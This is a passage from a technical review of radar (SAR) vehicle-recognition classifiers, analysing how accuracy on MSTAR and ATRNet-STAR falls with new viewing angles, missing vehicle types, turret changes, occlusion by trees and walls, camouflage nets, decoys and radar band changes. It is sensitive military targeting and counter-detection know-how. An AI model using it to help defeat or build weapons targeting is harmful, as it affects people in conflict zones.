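The ATRNet-STAR test is much harder. All its training images were taken at 15°, and all five scenes appear in both training and test, so only the angle is new.

| Network | SOC-40 | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 21.3% |
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 58.1% | 41.2% | 20.5% |
| ResNet34 | 91.7% | 55.9% | 38.3% | 17.4% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 54.0% | 32.7% | 12.3% |
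| LDSF (complex-valued) | 88.2% | 46.5% | 25.9% | 12.7% |
| ViT | 76.4% | 43.7% | 31.0% | 16.7% |
| MS-CVNet (complex-valued) | 80.9% | 39.2% | 19.2% | 8.1% |

ConvNeXt was the most accurate network at every angle, but at 60° it misclassified almost four out of five vehicles. HDANet and the two complex-valued networks led in the scene test, but they trailed ConvNeXt by 9 to 26 points at 30° and 45°. Liu and colleagues attribute the complex-valued networks' weaker results to the sensitivity of phase to angle.

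Some of the loss comes from a smaller training set. Shaya counted 22,520 images at 15°, which confirms the suspected copying error in the published figure. SOC-40 has three times as many training images. But Shaya trained a ConvNeXt on only 207 chips per type at 15°, and it scored 88.0% on held-out chips at the same angle, so the smaller training set probably explains no more than eight of the 33 points that the official ConvNeXt lost at 30°.

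Detectors, which have to find the vehicles as well as identify them, lost accuracy in a similar way. Liu and colleagues scored six detectors by mean average precision, counting a detection as correct if it had the right class and its box overlapped the labelled box enough. The best score was 95.5% on SOC-40, 57.3% at 30°, 35.0% at 45° and 9.9% at 60°.

### Why the two collections give such different losses

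A change from 17° to 45° on MSTAR is almost as large as a change from 15° to 45° on ATRNet-STAR. Yet the average method still scored 73% on MSTAR, while the best network scored 45% on ATRNet-STAR. Part of the difference is due to the higher chance level on MSTAR. One way to allow for this is to calculate how far a score lies between chance and 100%:

(accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance).

At 45° this gives 60% for MSTAR and 44% for ATRNet-STAR, and at 30° it gives 95% and 62%. The chance level therefore accounts for a good part of the difference at 45° but very little at 30°.

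More classes also make close look-alikes more likely. The MSTAR test has two tracked vehicles with different turrets and a small wheeled vehicle. ATRNet-STAR has 13 cars, 15 trucks, eight buses and vans, and four special vehicles. For a car 1.5 m high, changing the viewing angle from 15° to 30° shifts the roof by about half a metre in the image, which may well exceed the difference in length between two small cars.

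The two datasets also differ in their scenes. MSTAR vehicles stood on open grass, where a change of angle affects only the vehicle, its shadow and the grass. Most ATRNet-STAR images come from the city and the factory, where walls and trees hide different parts of the vehicle at each angle. The labellers left out some heavily hidden vehicles, so the published scores may be a little high.

ATRNet-STAR's training data also cover each vehicle type less densely than MSTAR's. At a 17° depression angle, MSTAR has about 299 views of each type, roughly a degree apart in azimuth. At 15°, ATRNet-STAR has about 563 images of each type, but these show only about 140 separate views, each in four polarizations, spread over several scenes and two radar bands.

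The classifiers also differed, with mostly sparse representation used on MSTAR and deep networks on ATRNet-STAR. Training the same network on three dissimilar ATRNet-STAR vehicle types would show how much the number and similarity of the classes matter. Without such a test, the MSTAR results are best treated as a favourable case because they cover only a few distinct vehicles in the open.

### Turning to an unseen side of the vehicle

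In ATRNet-STAR's azimuth test, networks train only on views from 0° to 60°, and the farthest test views are 150° from the nearest training view. ViT scored highest on this test, although it was one of the weakest networks under familiar conditions.

| Azimuth of the test images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° to 120° | 26.2% | 28.9% | 34.4% |
| 120° to 180° | 13.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
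| 180° to 240° | 19.9% | 23.0% | 20.8% |
| 240° to 300° | 10.6% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| 300° to 360° | 36.6% | 46.7% | 44.4% |
| All | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe ViT as insensitive to changes of azimuth, which is generous for a network that fell from 76.4% to 29.0%.

The scores depend on more than distance from the training views. They are highest between 300° and 360°, probably because most vehicles are nearly symmetrical. A view from 30° to the left of the front is roughly the mirror image of one from 30° to the right. Nine of the ten networks also scored higher at 180° to 240° than at 120° to 180°, which is closer to the training views. At 180° to 240°, the vehicle points in exactly the opposite direction to the training images, so its long sides lie along the same lines in the image, although the radar is facing the other end of the vehicle. No network reached 50%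 in any sector.

This test is harsher than most libraries would require, because a radar can fly around a parked vehicle and record it from every side, as happened for MSTAR. The result matters more for a vehicle that the radar has recorded only once or twice in passing. In the ATRNet-STAR scenes outside the city, a 60° range contains only two or three viewing directions, so the networks had little data showing how a vehicle's image changes as it turns.

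### Recent methods for coping with new angles

Liu and colleagues reported finding no good method for large changes of angle, and the 2025 results on their data do not change this. *SAR-GTR* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to at most 40 scattering centres, each described by seven values, including its position, strength, length and direction. One network learns from these centres and the distances between them, while a convolutional network processes the image itself. The method scored 37.75% over all the new depression angles and 27.14% in the azimuth test. The paper's comparison ranks it first on both but omits ConvNeXt, which scored 43.1% on the official depression test, and ViT, which scored 29.0% on azimuth.

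The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because SAR-GTR uses complex-valued data and ConvNeXt uses magnitude images. Data preparation also affects the scores. LDSF scored 28.3% in the official depression test and 36.98% in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, a difference larger than the gains reported for most new methods.

Xiong and colleagues argue that a graph of scattering centres copes well with new angles because the order in which the centres are listed doesn't matter. But ignoring the order can't restore a centre that has stopped reflecting, and their own images show that the number of centres changes with the depression angle. When they tested the graph networks without the extra convolutional network, an older design that always keeps nine centres was about as accurate as theirs in the depression-angle test (37.22% against 37.14%).

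Another approach is to give the network the depression angle along with the image. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) does this with a grid of ones and zeros, with ones filling the area below a line drawn at the depression angle. This could help when the training images cover several angles. If they all come from one angle, the grid never changes during training, so the network can't learn what a different grid means.

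Some new work, such as *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, still uses the easier MSTAR test. That data leaves little room for improvement at 30°, since 16 of the 18 older methods had already exceeded 96% accuracy on three target types by 2020.

### With the amount of training data held fixed

To remove the effect of training-set size, Shaya gave every network 230 chips per type, including 23 for validation. Shaya divided these equally among the training angles, tried all 14 combinations of one, two or three angles, and tested each network at the angles left out of its training. Results usually differed by less than a point between the three runs.

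Shaya reports a mean accuracy of 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The 30° figure is 38% if all six combinations count equally. In the more detailed results for a single training angle, the figures in brackets are for held-back chips at the training angle itself.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
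| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

Shaya sums this up as a loss of 15 to 20 points for every 15° of gap. But accuracy fell by about 29 points over the first 15°, then by 19 and 13 over the next two steps. Some of the first loss may be artificial because, as in the scene test, the held-back chips are probably easier to classify than chips from a new flight at the same angle.

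Accuracy also depends on more than the size of the gap between training and test angles. A 15° gap gave 71.9% accuracy in one case and 41.6% in another, and training at 45° worked better for images at 15° than for images at 60°, even though 15° is twice as far from 45°. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and bright points change fastest at steep angles. The geometry supports this for layover, but shadows change most at shallow angles. Coarser detail on the ground may also contribute to the poor results at 60°.

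Shaya used whole chips in this experiment, including the ground around the vehicle, so part of the loss may also come from the background becoming less useful for identifying the vehicle. Masking the ground would show how much of the loss comes from the vehicle itself.

Training on more images taken at the same angle improves accuracy only at nearby angles. Liu and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt on 2.7 times as many images at 15° as Shaya did. It scored 8.6 points higher than Shaya's model at 30° and 4.1 points higher at 45°, but 1.1 points lower at 60°. The two studies differ in other ways, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

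Spreading the same number of chips over more angles did not improve accuracy at unseen angles. With the nearest training angle 15° away, mean accuracy was 57.9% for one training angle, 57.5% for two and 56.3% for three. Adding a more distant angle could lower accuracy. At 45°, a network trained only at 30° scored 71.0%, while one trained at 15° and 30° scored 63.9%, because half its chips came from 15°, the less useful angle.

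A library can still benefit from more training angles, which leave fewer large gaps. Averaged over all four angles, including those used for training, the best single angle gives 62.5% accuracy, the best pair 69.8% and the best set of three 71.6%. These averages favour larger sets somewhat, because scores at the training angles are probably too high. But those scores would have to be almost 30 points too high to cancel the best pair's advantage over the best single angle. Shaya did not test the usual practical case, in which a new flight adds images to a library without removing any.

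### When only some vehicles are missing at an angle

In the tests described so far, the training data had no images of any vehicle type at the test angle. A real library is more likely to lack images of only a few vehicle types at a given angle. Shaya tested this case by training networks on images from two angles and testing them on images from the second.

In each run, 30 of the 40 types had 115 chips at each of the two angles. The other ten had all 230 of their chips at the first angle. Shaya ran the experiment four times, with a different group of ten each time, so that every type was missing from the second angle once, and compared the results with networks for which all 40 types were missing from the second angle.

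| Angles | Accuracy when all types are missing | Accuracy on missing types when the others are present | Accuracy on types that are present | Missing-type chips given the name of a present type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

Adding images of the other vehicles made the missing ones harder to recognize. At the largest gap, accuracy on them fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and to 2.7% in one group of ten.

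The likely reason is simple. During training, every chip at 60° shows one of the 30 types that are present. A network can recognize 60° images from their short shadows and strong layover, and it learns that such an image never shows one of the other ten types. In terms of probability, the network estimates

p(type | image) ∝ p(image | type, angle) × p(type | angle),

and the last factor is zero in the training data for a type that has no images at that angle. The network is drawing a correct conclusion from an incomplete library. If it applied this rule perfectly, it would never name a missing type at 60° at all.

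Shaya compares the 89.5% with the 75% of guesses that would fall on the 30 present types by chance. Looking only at wrong answers is more informative. By chance, about 77% of them would fall on present types, but the actual share was 98% at the largest gap, 96% for training at 15° and testing at 45°, and 84% at the smallest gap. Wrong answers were therefore biased toward present types in all three cases, even where accuracy hardly fell.

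An ordinary test could easily miss this problem. If the test set contained only the 30 types present at 60°, the network would score 68.6%, and the result would not reflect how it handles the other types. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident but reports only which type the network predicted, not how high it scored that type. The network also could not answer "unknown". The experiment used one kind of network and three pairs of angles, and the results varied considerably depending on which types were missing.

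### Would it help to pass such images to an analyst?

Shaya proposes, but did not test, a rule that does not require a better network. The software would compare each image's depression angle with the angles in the library for each candidate type, and pass the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. The depression angle is already available from the aircraft's position and the direction of its radar.

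How well the rule works depends on which types count as candidates. Suppose the software checks only the type that the network named. In the 60° experiment, the network misidentified 89.5% of the missing-type chips as a type that does have images at 60°. The gap for that type is zero, so all these wrong answers would pass. The analyst would receive only the other 10.5%, most of which the network had named correctly.

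To catch these errors, the software would have to check every type that might be present, including those the network scores as unlikely. But then, if even one type had no images at 60°, the software would send every 60° image to an analyst, including images of types the network recognizes fairly well. Other information, such as which vehicles are known to be in the area, could shorten the list of candidates, but the rule would then be only as reliable as that information.

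The acceptable change in viewing angle is also unknown. On MSTAR, most methods lost little accuracy when the angle changed by 13°, in tests with three vehicle types. On ATRNet-STAR, even a 15° change reduced accuracy noticeably, and the dataset has no smaller changes to test. Developers would have to measure the limit for their own vehicles and terrain. Slopes complicate this, because a vehicle on a 10° slope that faces the radar looks as it would on flat ground from an angle 10° steeper.

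Azimuth is harder to check than depression because it depends on which way the vehicle is facing. The software has to estimate that direction from the image, and Liu and colleagues warn that it can mistake one direction for another. A vehicle whose front and rear look alike could seem to match a library view from the opposite side.

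## What happens when the vehicle is altered, partly hidden or camouflaged?

A tank crew can change the tank's radar image by opening a hatch, turning the turret or strapping fuel drums to the rear. These changes add, remove or move some of the bright points that help a classifier identify the type of vehicle. Trees, walls and nets can also hide part of the tank.

### How equipment and moving parts change the echo

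Engineers describe the strength of an echo by its radar cross-section, the cross-sectional area of a metal sphere that would return the same energy. For a flat plate seen square on, or a right-angled corner that sends the pulse back the way it came, the cross-section is

σ = 4πA² / λ²,

where λ is the wavelength and A is the area, as seen from the radar, that reflects the pulse straight back. Suppose the crew opens a square hatch 0.5 m wide, so that it stands upright and faces the radar. Together with the half-metre of roof in front of it, the hatch forms a corner. At a depression angle of 30°, A is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × sin 30° = 0.25 m². In the X-band this gives a cross-section of about 800 m², as much as a metal sphere 32 m across.

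Real hatches are rounded and real roofs are uneven, so the actual echo would be much weaker. The echo also covers only a narrow range of angles, and for an ideal hatch of this width it disappears once the tank has turned 1.8°. An open hatch can therefore add a very bright point to one image and almost nothing to the next.

Side skirts are plates that hang over the road wheels. On a vehicle without skirts, the wheels, tracks and hull form many small corners, which return some energy over a wide range of directions. A skirt covers these corners with a flat surface that, together with the ground, produces a bright line when the radar is exactly side-on to the vehicle, and little at other angles. A fuel drum mounted across the rear adds a bright line when the radar is behind the vehicle, and makes the vehicle longer. Liu and colleagues warn that modifications can change a vehicle's size, which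 matters for classifiers that use measured dimensions.

When the turret turns, its plates, corners and gun barrel move to new positions, and it hides one part of the deck and uncovers another. The echoes from the hull should mostly stay where they were, except those that bounce between hull and turret.

### Turned turrets in measured images

A reference library can't cover every combination of hull and turret position, because recording each in one-degree steps would take 360 × 360 = 129,600 images of a single tank at each depression angle. In *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, Jones and Bhanu (2001) instead looked for scattering centres that stay in place when the turret turns, so that the library would need only images with the turret straight ahead.

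One study used MSTAR images of a T-72 and a ZSU-23-4 at a depression angle of 30°, with the turret straight ahead and then turned 45° to the right. For each hull direction, it compared the 40 strongest scattering centres from each of the two turret positions, after shifting one pattern to fit the other as well as possible. On average, 17% of the T-72's centres and 16% of the ZSU-23-4's were in exactly the same pixel, and 58% and 55% matched to within one pixel.

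Some of the matches counted under the looser tolerance must be coincidences. A match within one pixel means that a scattering centre falls anywhere in a square of 3 × 3 pixels. Forty such squares can cover up to 360 pixels, and the hull of a T-72, about 7 m by 3.6 m, fills only about 630 pixels at 0.2 m per pixel. Points in two unrelated patterns of 40 would therefore often match by chance, especially after a search for the best fit.

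The low figure for exact matches is also hard to interpret. In images that Jones and Bhanu computed from 3D models, about 48% of the centres kept their exact position. The lowest share, 38%, was for the M1A1 tank, which has a large turret. Measured images vary for other reasons too, including noise and small errors in position. Comparing two measured images of the same tank with its turret unmoved would show how much of the 83% loss in exact matches is due to the turret, but that comparison is missing.

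Jones and Bhanu nevertheless report excellent recognition of the two vehicles when their software compared both the positions and the strengths of the centres. The method in their earlier paper, Bhanu and Jones (1999), *Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations*, allowed differences of one pixel in position and about 10% in radar cross-section, and identified vehicles with turned turrets or different equipment. The turret measurements cover only two vehicles and one turret angle, so we can infer little from them about a turret pointing backwards.

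A turntable makes it easier to isolate the effect of a change, because researchers can move one part of the vehicle at a time and leave everything else alone. The radar stays on a tower while the vehicle rotates beneath it. Kempf, Peichl and colleagues (2004), in *ATR Perfomance at Extended Operating Conditions for highly resolved ISAR-images*, used this method at the German Aerospace Center to study small changes in moving parts and in the angle of view. They built their templates from the most stable scattering points. Every vehicle on a turntable has the same surroundings, so a classifier can't use the ground to tell them apart, but the vehicle is never measured in a field or beside a wall.

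### Other T-72s and BMP-2s

The standard MSTAR tests of variants use eleven T-72s and three BMP-2s, identified by serial number. The other eight types in the ten-class data have one vehicle each, so in these tests they can only serve as wrong answers that the classifier might choose.

Wang and colleagues trained their network on 17° images of four vehicles: T-72 number 132, BMP-2 number 9563, a BTR-70 and a BRDM-2. They then tested it on 15° and 17° images of five T-72s that they class as different versions. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* describes nearly the same test for VGG16, with BMP-2 number C21 in the training set instead of 9563. It gives results with and without the extra network meant to suppress the ground.

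| T-72 in the test | Chips | VGG16 | VGG16 with the extra network | Network of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S7 | 419 | 79.7% | 80.2% | 98.3% |
| A32 | 572 | 88.5% | 96.0% | 100% |
| A62 | 573 | 95.6% | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| A63 | 573 | 94.9% | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| A64 | 573 | 92.8% | 95.6% | 100% |
| All | 2,710 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 99.2% |

VGG16 missed one in five images of the variant S7 but fewer than one in twenty of A62. A good average accuracy over several variants can therefore hide poor accuracy on one of them.

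The two networks differ by almost 19 points on S7, although they learned the T-72 from the same tank. Wang and colleagues cut ten random 88 × 88 pixel windows from every training chip, which gave their network many more examples with less ground in them. They also trained it to outline the vehicle, using hand-drawn outlines. VGG16 received the original 128 × 128 pixel chips and no outlines. Either difference could explain the gap, and nobody has tested them separately on these tanks.

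In a second test, Wang and colleagues used vehicles they class as having different configurations. The network correctly classified between 99.1% and 100% of the images of each of five more T-72s. It was less accurate on the BMP-2s, at 96.0% for number C21 and 93.9% for number 9566. (The published figure for 9566 is 96.93%, but the errors listed beside it add up to 6.1%, and only 93.9% fits the overall score of 98.36%.) The network misclassified 43 BMP-2 images, 31 of them as T-72s.

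In the same paper's comparison, four older methods lost more accuracy than the deep network. They scored 80% to 85% on the five T-72 versions, compared with 90% to 97% on the ten-class test. The deep network scored 99.2% and 99.1% on the two tests.

### Why a score of 99% on variants may mislead

The test of T-72 versions contains only T-72s, so a program that always answered "T-72" would score 100%, and any bias towards that answer raises a network's score. The second test suggests that the network of Wang and colleagues has this bias, since most of its errors on BMP-2s were to label them T-72s.

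The T-72 is also the only tank among the four possible answers. The others are an infantry fighting vehicle and two wheeled vehicles, so the network never has to separate an unfamiliar T-72 from a T-62 or a self-propelled howitzer. In the same group's depression-angle test, the possible answers included the 2S1 howitzer, and the network classified 11.8% of the T-72 images at 30° as a 2S1, its only errors on the T-72. The tank in those images was almost certainly A64, which scored 100% in the version test. Both the angle and the list of possible answers differed between the two tests, so the results don't show which change caused the errors.

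Some versions of the test also include vehicles the classifier saw in training. In the most common variant test, according to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's survey, the classifier trains on a BMP-2, a T-72, a BTR-60 and a T-62. The test set uses new BMP-2s and T-72s but the same BTR-60 and T-62. By the survey's counts, these two familiar vehicles supply 468 of the 1,246 test images, or 38%. A classifier that correctly identified every image of the familiar vehicles and 90% of the images of new ones would score about 94% overall.

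The test also includes only five vehicles, and as in the standard test, the number of vehicles matters more than the number of chips. VGG16's scores vary so much across the five that the margin of error for the average T-72 is about eight points either way. The scores of Wang and colleagues' network are close together, so its margin is only about one point. Neither margin covers tanks whose equipment differs more than it does among these five.

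The ground may also have affected these scores. Most of the public images come from one site, so the test vehicles may have stood on grass much like that around the T-72 in training, in which case the background shortcut would have raised their scores. If S7 stood on different grass, the shortcut would have lowered its score, and the 79.7% would be partly due to the grass rather than the tank. The extra network in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* raised the score on A32 by 7.5 points but on S7 by only half a point. This would suggest that S7's equipment lowered its score, if there were good evidence that the method suppresses the effect of the ground.

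Variants make the task harder even when all of them appear in the training data. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found an average accuracy of 96.5% on the full ten-class test, which has three BMP-2s and three T-72s in both the training and test images. The average was 99.1% on a smaller version with one BMP-2 and one T-72. The error rate was therefore nearly four times as high on the full test, though the comparison is rough because the two averages come from different groups of methods. The 99.1% that Wang and colleagues report for familiar conditions also comes from the smaller version.

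This fits results from the 1990s. *Class separability assessments and MSE algorithm robustness* (Worrell, Parker and Bryant, 1997) describes earlier experiments in which vehicles of some types differed so much from one another that they were hard to classify. Templates that combined several variants helped, but making them requires images of those variants, which an army doesn't have if it has captured or photographed only one example of a new vehicle.

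### Blanking out part of the vehicle

Most published scores for partly hidden vehicles come from edited MSTAR chips of all ten vehicle types. Researchers hide 10% to 50% of the target, usually by setting pixels to zero.

In the T-72 example, the hull covers 35 × 18 pixels, or 630 in all. To hide 30% of it, starting from the rear, a researcher sets 189 pixels to zero. These make up 10.5 columns, or the last 2.1 m of the tank. The rest of the hull, the shadow and the grass keep the values that the radar recorded. The researcher then tests a classifier trained on complete vehicles on chips altered this way and counts how often it still answers "T-72".

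Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf conclude that most families of methods perform well in this test. However, the test leaves the ground intact, which may help the classifiers. Shaya's network scored 73.3% on MSTAR even with the whole vehicle removed. The black patch can also cause errors because it is unfamiliar, as it may have done in the masking tests of Belloni and colleagues. The test doesn't separate the accuracy gained from the ground from the accuracy lost to the patch.

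Bhanu and Jones (2000), in *Recognizing occluded MSTAR targets*, report excellent results with up to 70% of the target hidden. Their simulation removes scattering centres, rather than pixels, in order from one side of the vehicle, then adds the same number at random positions to represent echoes from the obstacle. This is more realistic than a black patch, although real echoes from a tree are not scattered at random over the vehicle.

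The 70% result applies to forced recognition, in which the software has to choose one of the types it knows. Bhanu and Jones found a practical limit when other vehicles were present, because a fully visible vehicle of an unknown type can resemble a known vehicle that is mostly hidden. Their method compares the relative positions of pairs of scattering centres, and 40 centres form 780 pairs. If 70% of the centres disappear, the remaining 12 form only 66 pairs, or 8% of the original number. Sixty-six matching pairs may be enough to identify the right type from the library, but an unknown truck could produce about as many by accident. If the software accepts such weak matches, it will label many unfamiliar objects as known types, and if it rejects them, it will miss the hidden tanks.

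### Trees and walls

At that time, researchers had reported measured images of vehicles in revetments and behind walls, but those images were not public. ATRNet-STAR now includes public images in which real objects hide part of the vehicle, and these look different from the edited images.

A tree between the radar and the vehicle weakens the echo twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. It also sends back an echo of its own. If a share t of the power gets through in each direction, P₀ is the power that the vehicle would return without the tree, and P₁ is the power that the tree returns into the same pixel, the radar records

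P = t²P₀ + P₁ + 2t√(P₀P₁) · cos φ,

where φ is the phase difference between the two echoes. Suppose P₀ is 100, P₁ is 10 and a quarter of the power gets through each way. The vehicle's own echo drops to 6.25. But the recorded value can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 32, depending on φ, which changes from pixel to pixel in an unpredictable way. A test image with zeros would contain 0 for every one of these pixels. The real image contains a grainy patch that is sometimes brighter than the grass, and a classifier may mistake its bright grains for parts of the vehicle.

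A solid wall completely hides whatever lies in its radar shadow, but that is rarely just one end of the vehicle. At a distance d behind a wall of height H, the shadow reaches up to H − d · tan δ, where δ is the depression angle. If the wall is 5 m high, the vehicle is 12 m behind it and the depression angle is 15°, everything below 1.8 m is in shadow. Only the top half-metre of a vehicle 2.3 m high is then visible to the radar, without the wheels, tracks or lower hull. At 30° the whole vehicle is visible. No MSTAR test that blanks out columns of pixels resembles this case.

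Liu and colleagues show both effects with one car, a Chang'an sport utility vehicle, recorded on bare soil, at the factory and in the woodland. On bare soil, the car and its shadow are easy to see. At the factory, shadows from buildings and roadside trees can cover the car and weaken its echo. In the woodland, nearby trees appear to lean over the car in the image and add bright points that don't belong to it. The car's own shadow is also less distinct at the factory and in the woodland.

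It is unclear how much these differences contribute to the losses in the scene test. The annotations record the vehicle's type and size, its place in the image, and the radar settings, but not how much of the vehicle is hidden. Researchers would have to estimate the hidden share for each image before they could plot accuracy against it, as they do for edited MSTAR chips.

The published image counts give an idea of how many heavily hidden vehicles the labellers left out. A full set for the woodland's 11 vehicle types, with four depression angles, 12 azimuths, two bands and four polarizations in both coordinate systems, would contain 8,448 images. The bare-soil set has that many, but the woodland set has 8,094, so about 4% are missing. The same calculation gives about 9% missing for the city. If all of these were left out because of heavy concealment, and a classifier would have failed on every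 one, including them would lower the woodland and city scores by at most a tenth of their value.

Detectors performed better in the woodland than most classifiers did. The six that Liu and colleagues tested had mean average precisions of 20% to 33% there. SARATR-X reached 25% as a detector, compared with 2.7% accuracy as a classifier. The two measures are not equivalent, but the gap is large. Detectors learn from boxes drawn around the vehicles, which may teach them to separate vehicles from trees. Liu and colleagues cite this ability as an advantage of detection. The best detector still performed far worse in the woodland than on familiar scenes.

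A radar with a longer wavelength could detect more through leaves, but in less detail. Leaves and twigs are about as large as a 3 cm wave and scatter it strongly, while waves several metres long pass through a canopy much more easily. The band at those longer wavelengths is narrow, which limits resolution. A radar that used everything from 20 to 90 MHz would have a bandwidth of 70 MHz and could not separate points less than 2.1 m apart in distance. A T-72 would be three or four resolution cells long, which may be enough to detect an object but provides very little detail for identifying it.

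### Camouflage nets and decoys

The standard public benchmarks don't show how much accuracy radar, visible or infrared classifiers lose when a vehicle is under a camouflage net. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list five kinds of changed-condition test as the most common on MSTAR: depression angle, variants, noise, blanked-out areas and resolution. Neither these nor the official ATRNet-STAR tests include nets. Both datasets contain only radar images, so they can't show how nets affect visible or infrared classifiers. Military laboratories may have measured these effects on their own images.

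A camouflage net made only of thin plastic or cloth lets most of a 3 cm radar wave through, while one with conducting fibres absorbs or scatters part of it. If half of the power gets through in each direction, the vehicle's echo falls to a quarter. An even loss would make the vehicle fainter without changing the pattern of its bright points, so a classifier that adjusts for brightness might lose little accuracy. The net's own echoes would do more harm, because they fill in gaps between the points and blur the outline. Poles that hold the net away from the hull also change the shape of the shadow. These effects are inferred from physics, and converting them into percentage points of accuracy would require images of the same vehicle with and without its net.

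The effect of a camouflage net would differ between sensors. A visible-light camera records the net's colour and texture, and perhaps some of the vehicle through the holes. An infrared camera records mostly the temperature of the net's surface, and a net that matches the grass in colour can still be warmer or cooler than it. That difference changes during the day and after the engine has run. A net that defeats one classifier may do little against another, so results from one sensor can't be applied to the others.

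Decoys pose a different problem because there is no vehicle to identify. An inflatable rubber tank may look convincing in a photograph, but it reflects little radar energy unless its makers add metal surfaces or corners. To deceive an infrared camera, it also needs a heat source in the right place. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe "slicy", the artificial test object in MSTAR, as a decoy, but most studies leave it out. It is a set of simple geometric shapes, so results on it would not show how a classifier responds to a copy of a T-72.

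The useful measurement would be the share of decoys that a classifier accepts as vehicles when its threshold is set to accept most real vehicles. Ordinary accuracy does not measure this, and even a fairly low share can matter. If a classifier accepts 90% of real tanks and 30% of decoys, then in an area with 20 tanks and 60 decoys it would report 36 tanks, half of which would be decoys.

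## What happens when the radar itself changes?

An unchanged vehicle can produce a different image if a different radar records it or an operator changes the radar's settings. An air force that buys a new radar needs to know whether its classifier will still work or whether it has to record every vehicle in its library again.

### What the settings do to a chip

ATRNet-STAR's radar works at 9.6 GHz in the X-band and 14.6 GHz in the Ku-band, with wavelengths of 3.1 cm and 2.1 cm. The outline of the vehicle and its shadow depend on geometry, so they stay much the same in both bands. The bright points can change a lot, because echoes within one pixel add up or cancel depending on how many wavelengths separate them. If two equal reflectors share a pixel and one is 1 cm farther from the radar, together they return 0.7 times the power of a single reflector in the X-band, but 4.0 times in the Ku-band.

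Changing the radar band also changes how the ground looks. By a common rule, a surface reflects like a mirror if its bumps are lower than λ/(8 sin δ), where λ is the wavelength and δ is the depression angle. At 30° this limit is about 8 mm in the X-band and 5 mm in the Ku-band, so fine gravel can look dark in the X-band and brighter in the Ku-band.

Changing the polarization brings out different parts of the vehicle. A flat plate returns the wave in its original polarization, and so does a corner formed by two plates if the fold between them is horizontal or vertical. If the fold is tilted by an angle θ, a fraction sin²(2θ) of the power returns in the other polarization, or half at 22.5° and all at 45°. Images made by transmitting one polarization and receiving the other (HV and VH) therefore emphasize tilted edges and branches. HV and VH images look almost the same because the wave travels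 the same path in reverse.

Coarser resolution merges neighbouring bright points. Receiver noise adds random energy to every pixel and is easiest to see in the shadow. Doubling the distance cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to about an eighth if the transmitter, antenna and resolution stay the same. Software then focuses the echoes and compresses their huge range of brightness. In ATRNet-STAR's ordinary images, it compresses the range to 256 grey levels. Two programs that compress the range differently would give the same car a different contrast.

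### A new band or polarization

Liu and colleagues tested the change of band in both directions, but changed the polarization only from HH to the others.

| Network | SOC-40 | X to Ku | Ku to X | HH to VV | HH to HV | HH to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 89.2% | 89.1% | 87.5% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 88.4% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 82.4% | 83.1% |
| ResNet34 | 91.7% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 69.4% | 70.5% |
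| HDANet | 89.1% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 63.0% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT | 76.4% | 65.7% | 62.3% | 55.2% | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| LDSF (complex-valued) | 88.2% | 60.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| MS-CVNet (complex-valued) | 80.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 52.0% | 45.8% | 49.0% |

The two best networks, ConvNeXt and SARATR-X, lost 7 to 8 percentage points of accuracy when the radar changed from X-band to Ku-band, and 12 to 13 points with new polarizations. Liu and colleagues write that both networks handle these changes "very effectively". That is a fair description compared with the 33 points ConvNeXt lost when the depression angle changed by 15°. But ConvNeXt's error rate still rose from 4.0% to 11.6% with the new band and to 16.9% with the new polarizations.

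Four of the six detectors lost about 30 points of mean average precision when the polarization changed, compared with 14 to 17 points when the radar changed from X-band to Ku-band. CenterNet lost only nine points with the new polarizations, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the detector's design.

Smaller training sets could account for much of the loss. The band test had 27,711 training images and the polarization test had 24,361, both less than half as many as SOC-40. On SOC-50, which has even fewer training images but no deliberate change of conditions, ConvNeXt scored 81.6%, slightly less than it scored on the new polarizations. But SOC-50 also has more types to tell apart, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training set size. A better baseline would be the same network trained on 24,361 images of mixed polarization and tested on the same images as in the polarization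 test.

The band test and SOC-40 also differ in their scenes. The band test leaves out the X-band-only city images, which make up 43% of the whole collection. The two open scenes make up 35% of the images in the band test but 20% of those in SOC-40, which probably makes the band test a little easier.

### Shared flights and shared ground

In the polarization test, the training and test images come from the same flights, because the radar recorded all four polarizations of each look. Almost every test image therefore shows a vehicle that also appears in the training images in the same place, from the same angle, and beside the same wall or tree.

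This is less certain for the band test. Liu and colleagues mention two antennas on the drone but do not say whether it recorded both bands on the same flights. The X-band and Ku-band sets differ by only 52 images, which suggests that most views exist in both. They moved vehicles around the factory and flew there several times, so some vehicle positions may differ between the bands. Both bands cover the same 40 vehicle types, four scenes and planned viewing angles.

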